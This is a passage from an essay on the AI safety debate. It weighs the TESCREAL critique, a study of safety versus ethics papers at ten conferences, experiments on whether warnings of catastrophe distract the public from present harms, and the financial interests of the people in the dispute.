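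A very different objection comes from the left. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argued in 2024 that much of the AI safety movement descends intellectually from eugenics. They use the label TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, a set of overlapping movements that mostly hope to create a superior intelligence. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) summarises the critique that these movements inherited eugenicist ideas about IQ, promise a utopia, and use the threat of an apocalypse as a reason to build the technology first. According to this critique, the movements never see harm to Black people or poor people as large enough to count, because it does not threaten the whole species.

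The critique does explain some campaigners' priorities. Asked on television about dangers such as biometric surveillance, Max Tegmark of FLI replied that "once we're all extinct, you know, all these other issues cease to even matter". But we cannot judge whether an idea is true from its history. Geoffrey Hinton became worried because of what language models could do, and the Pope did not get his views from transhumanists. Anyone who wants to show that the warnings are false has to address the evidence from the models and the incidents.

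Silva and Oduro tried to measure the effect on research by using language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5 to 6.4 percent of the total and overtook ethics papers. Harm to people or social groups was mentioned in 11 percent of safety abstracts, compared with 78 percent of ethics abstracts. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities.

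Some of this follows from Silva and Oduro's definitions. They deliberately used the narrow meaning of safety found in companies' own policies, and normally counted research on social bias as ethics. They acknowledge the problem and checked the result with measures that do not depend on the category. Their examples of safety tools causing present harm are also persuasive. For example, researchers have found that filters for toxic language work badly for speakers of African American English, but they publish this as ethics research, where safety specialists may not see it.

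Their figures do not show that safety research displaced ethics research. Ethics papers nearly quadrupled, from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, and stayed between 5 and 7 percent of the total, although their share fell somewhat at the technical conferences. Most of the safety research was not about catastrophe either, with only 28 papers mainly about controlling AI, deceptive models, dangerous capabilities or biological risks.

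Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of catastrophe distract the public from AI's immediate harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or AI's benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how serious they would be.

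People who read about catastrophe became more convinced that AI could cause one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently become less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, and every group rated such immediate harms as more likely than catastrophe. In the second experiment, readers of the catastrophe headlines did rate the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference just missed the usual standard of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not appear in the larger third experiment.

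These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about present harms, but they cannot show the effect of years of such headlines. Participants could also rate every danger highly without having to choose between them, whereas legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that the results leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

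The evidence about institutions is mixed. Most safety policies that frontier developers publish have no trigger for discrimination, though Silva and Oduro found exceptions at Nvidia and Cohere. SB 53 requires large developers to publish plans only for catastrophic risk. The European Omnibus mainly delayed rules that civil-rights groups had fought for, though the official reason was missing technical standards. But the foundations behind Humanity AI committed large sums to addressing present harms while warnings of catastrophe were widespread. To settle the question, someone would have to track budgets, hearings and enforcement staff over several years and check whether work on discrimination shrank where work on catastrophe grew.

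Campaigners also have a practical reason to care about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that talk of extinction has not produced lasting public action, and that concern rises when people hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can make other catastrophes more likely. For example, a society divided by disinformation may respond badly to a pandemic or a war. Some measures, such as independent audits, could cover both present and catastrophic harms if legislators wrote them that way.

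### Separating an argument from its author

Almost everyone in this dispute has a stake in its outcome. CCIA lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. OpenAI asked the White House in March 2025 to override state AI laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys" when Sacks attacked it, and that Hoffman disclosed his venture firm's investment in the company. Safety researchers depend on a few donors who fear catastrophe, and critics of safety research also need grants and publications. Wei and colleagues note that even accusations of regulatory capture can serve the accuser, and cite Andreessen Horowitz among their examples.

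A source's interest matters most when readers have to take its word for something. For example, Anthropic says it delayed a model, but outsiders cannot check the original schedule. Wagener published his assumptions and yearly figures, so anyone can find the weak step in his $600 billion estimate without knowing who pays him. The estimate would have the same weakness if a university had published it, and his point about contradictory age-check laws would be just as good if it came from EPIC.

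The same standard applies to Jacob Coxon. Townhall reports that he once took a scholarship from Dustin Moskovitz's foundation and that groups with money from Jaan Tallinn's fund spread his resignation post. Those facts may help explain why so many people saw the post, but they have no bearing on whether executives at Anthropic and OpenAI were more frightened in private than in public. Other employees could confirm or deny that.
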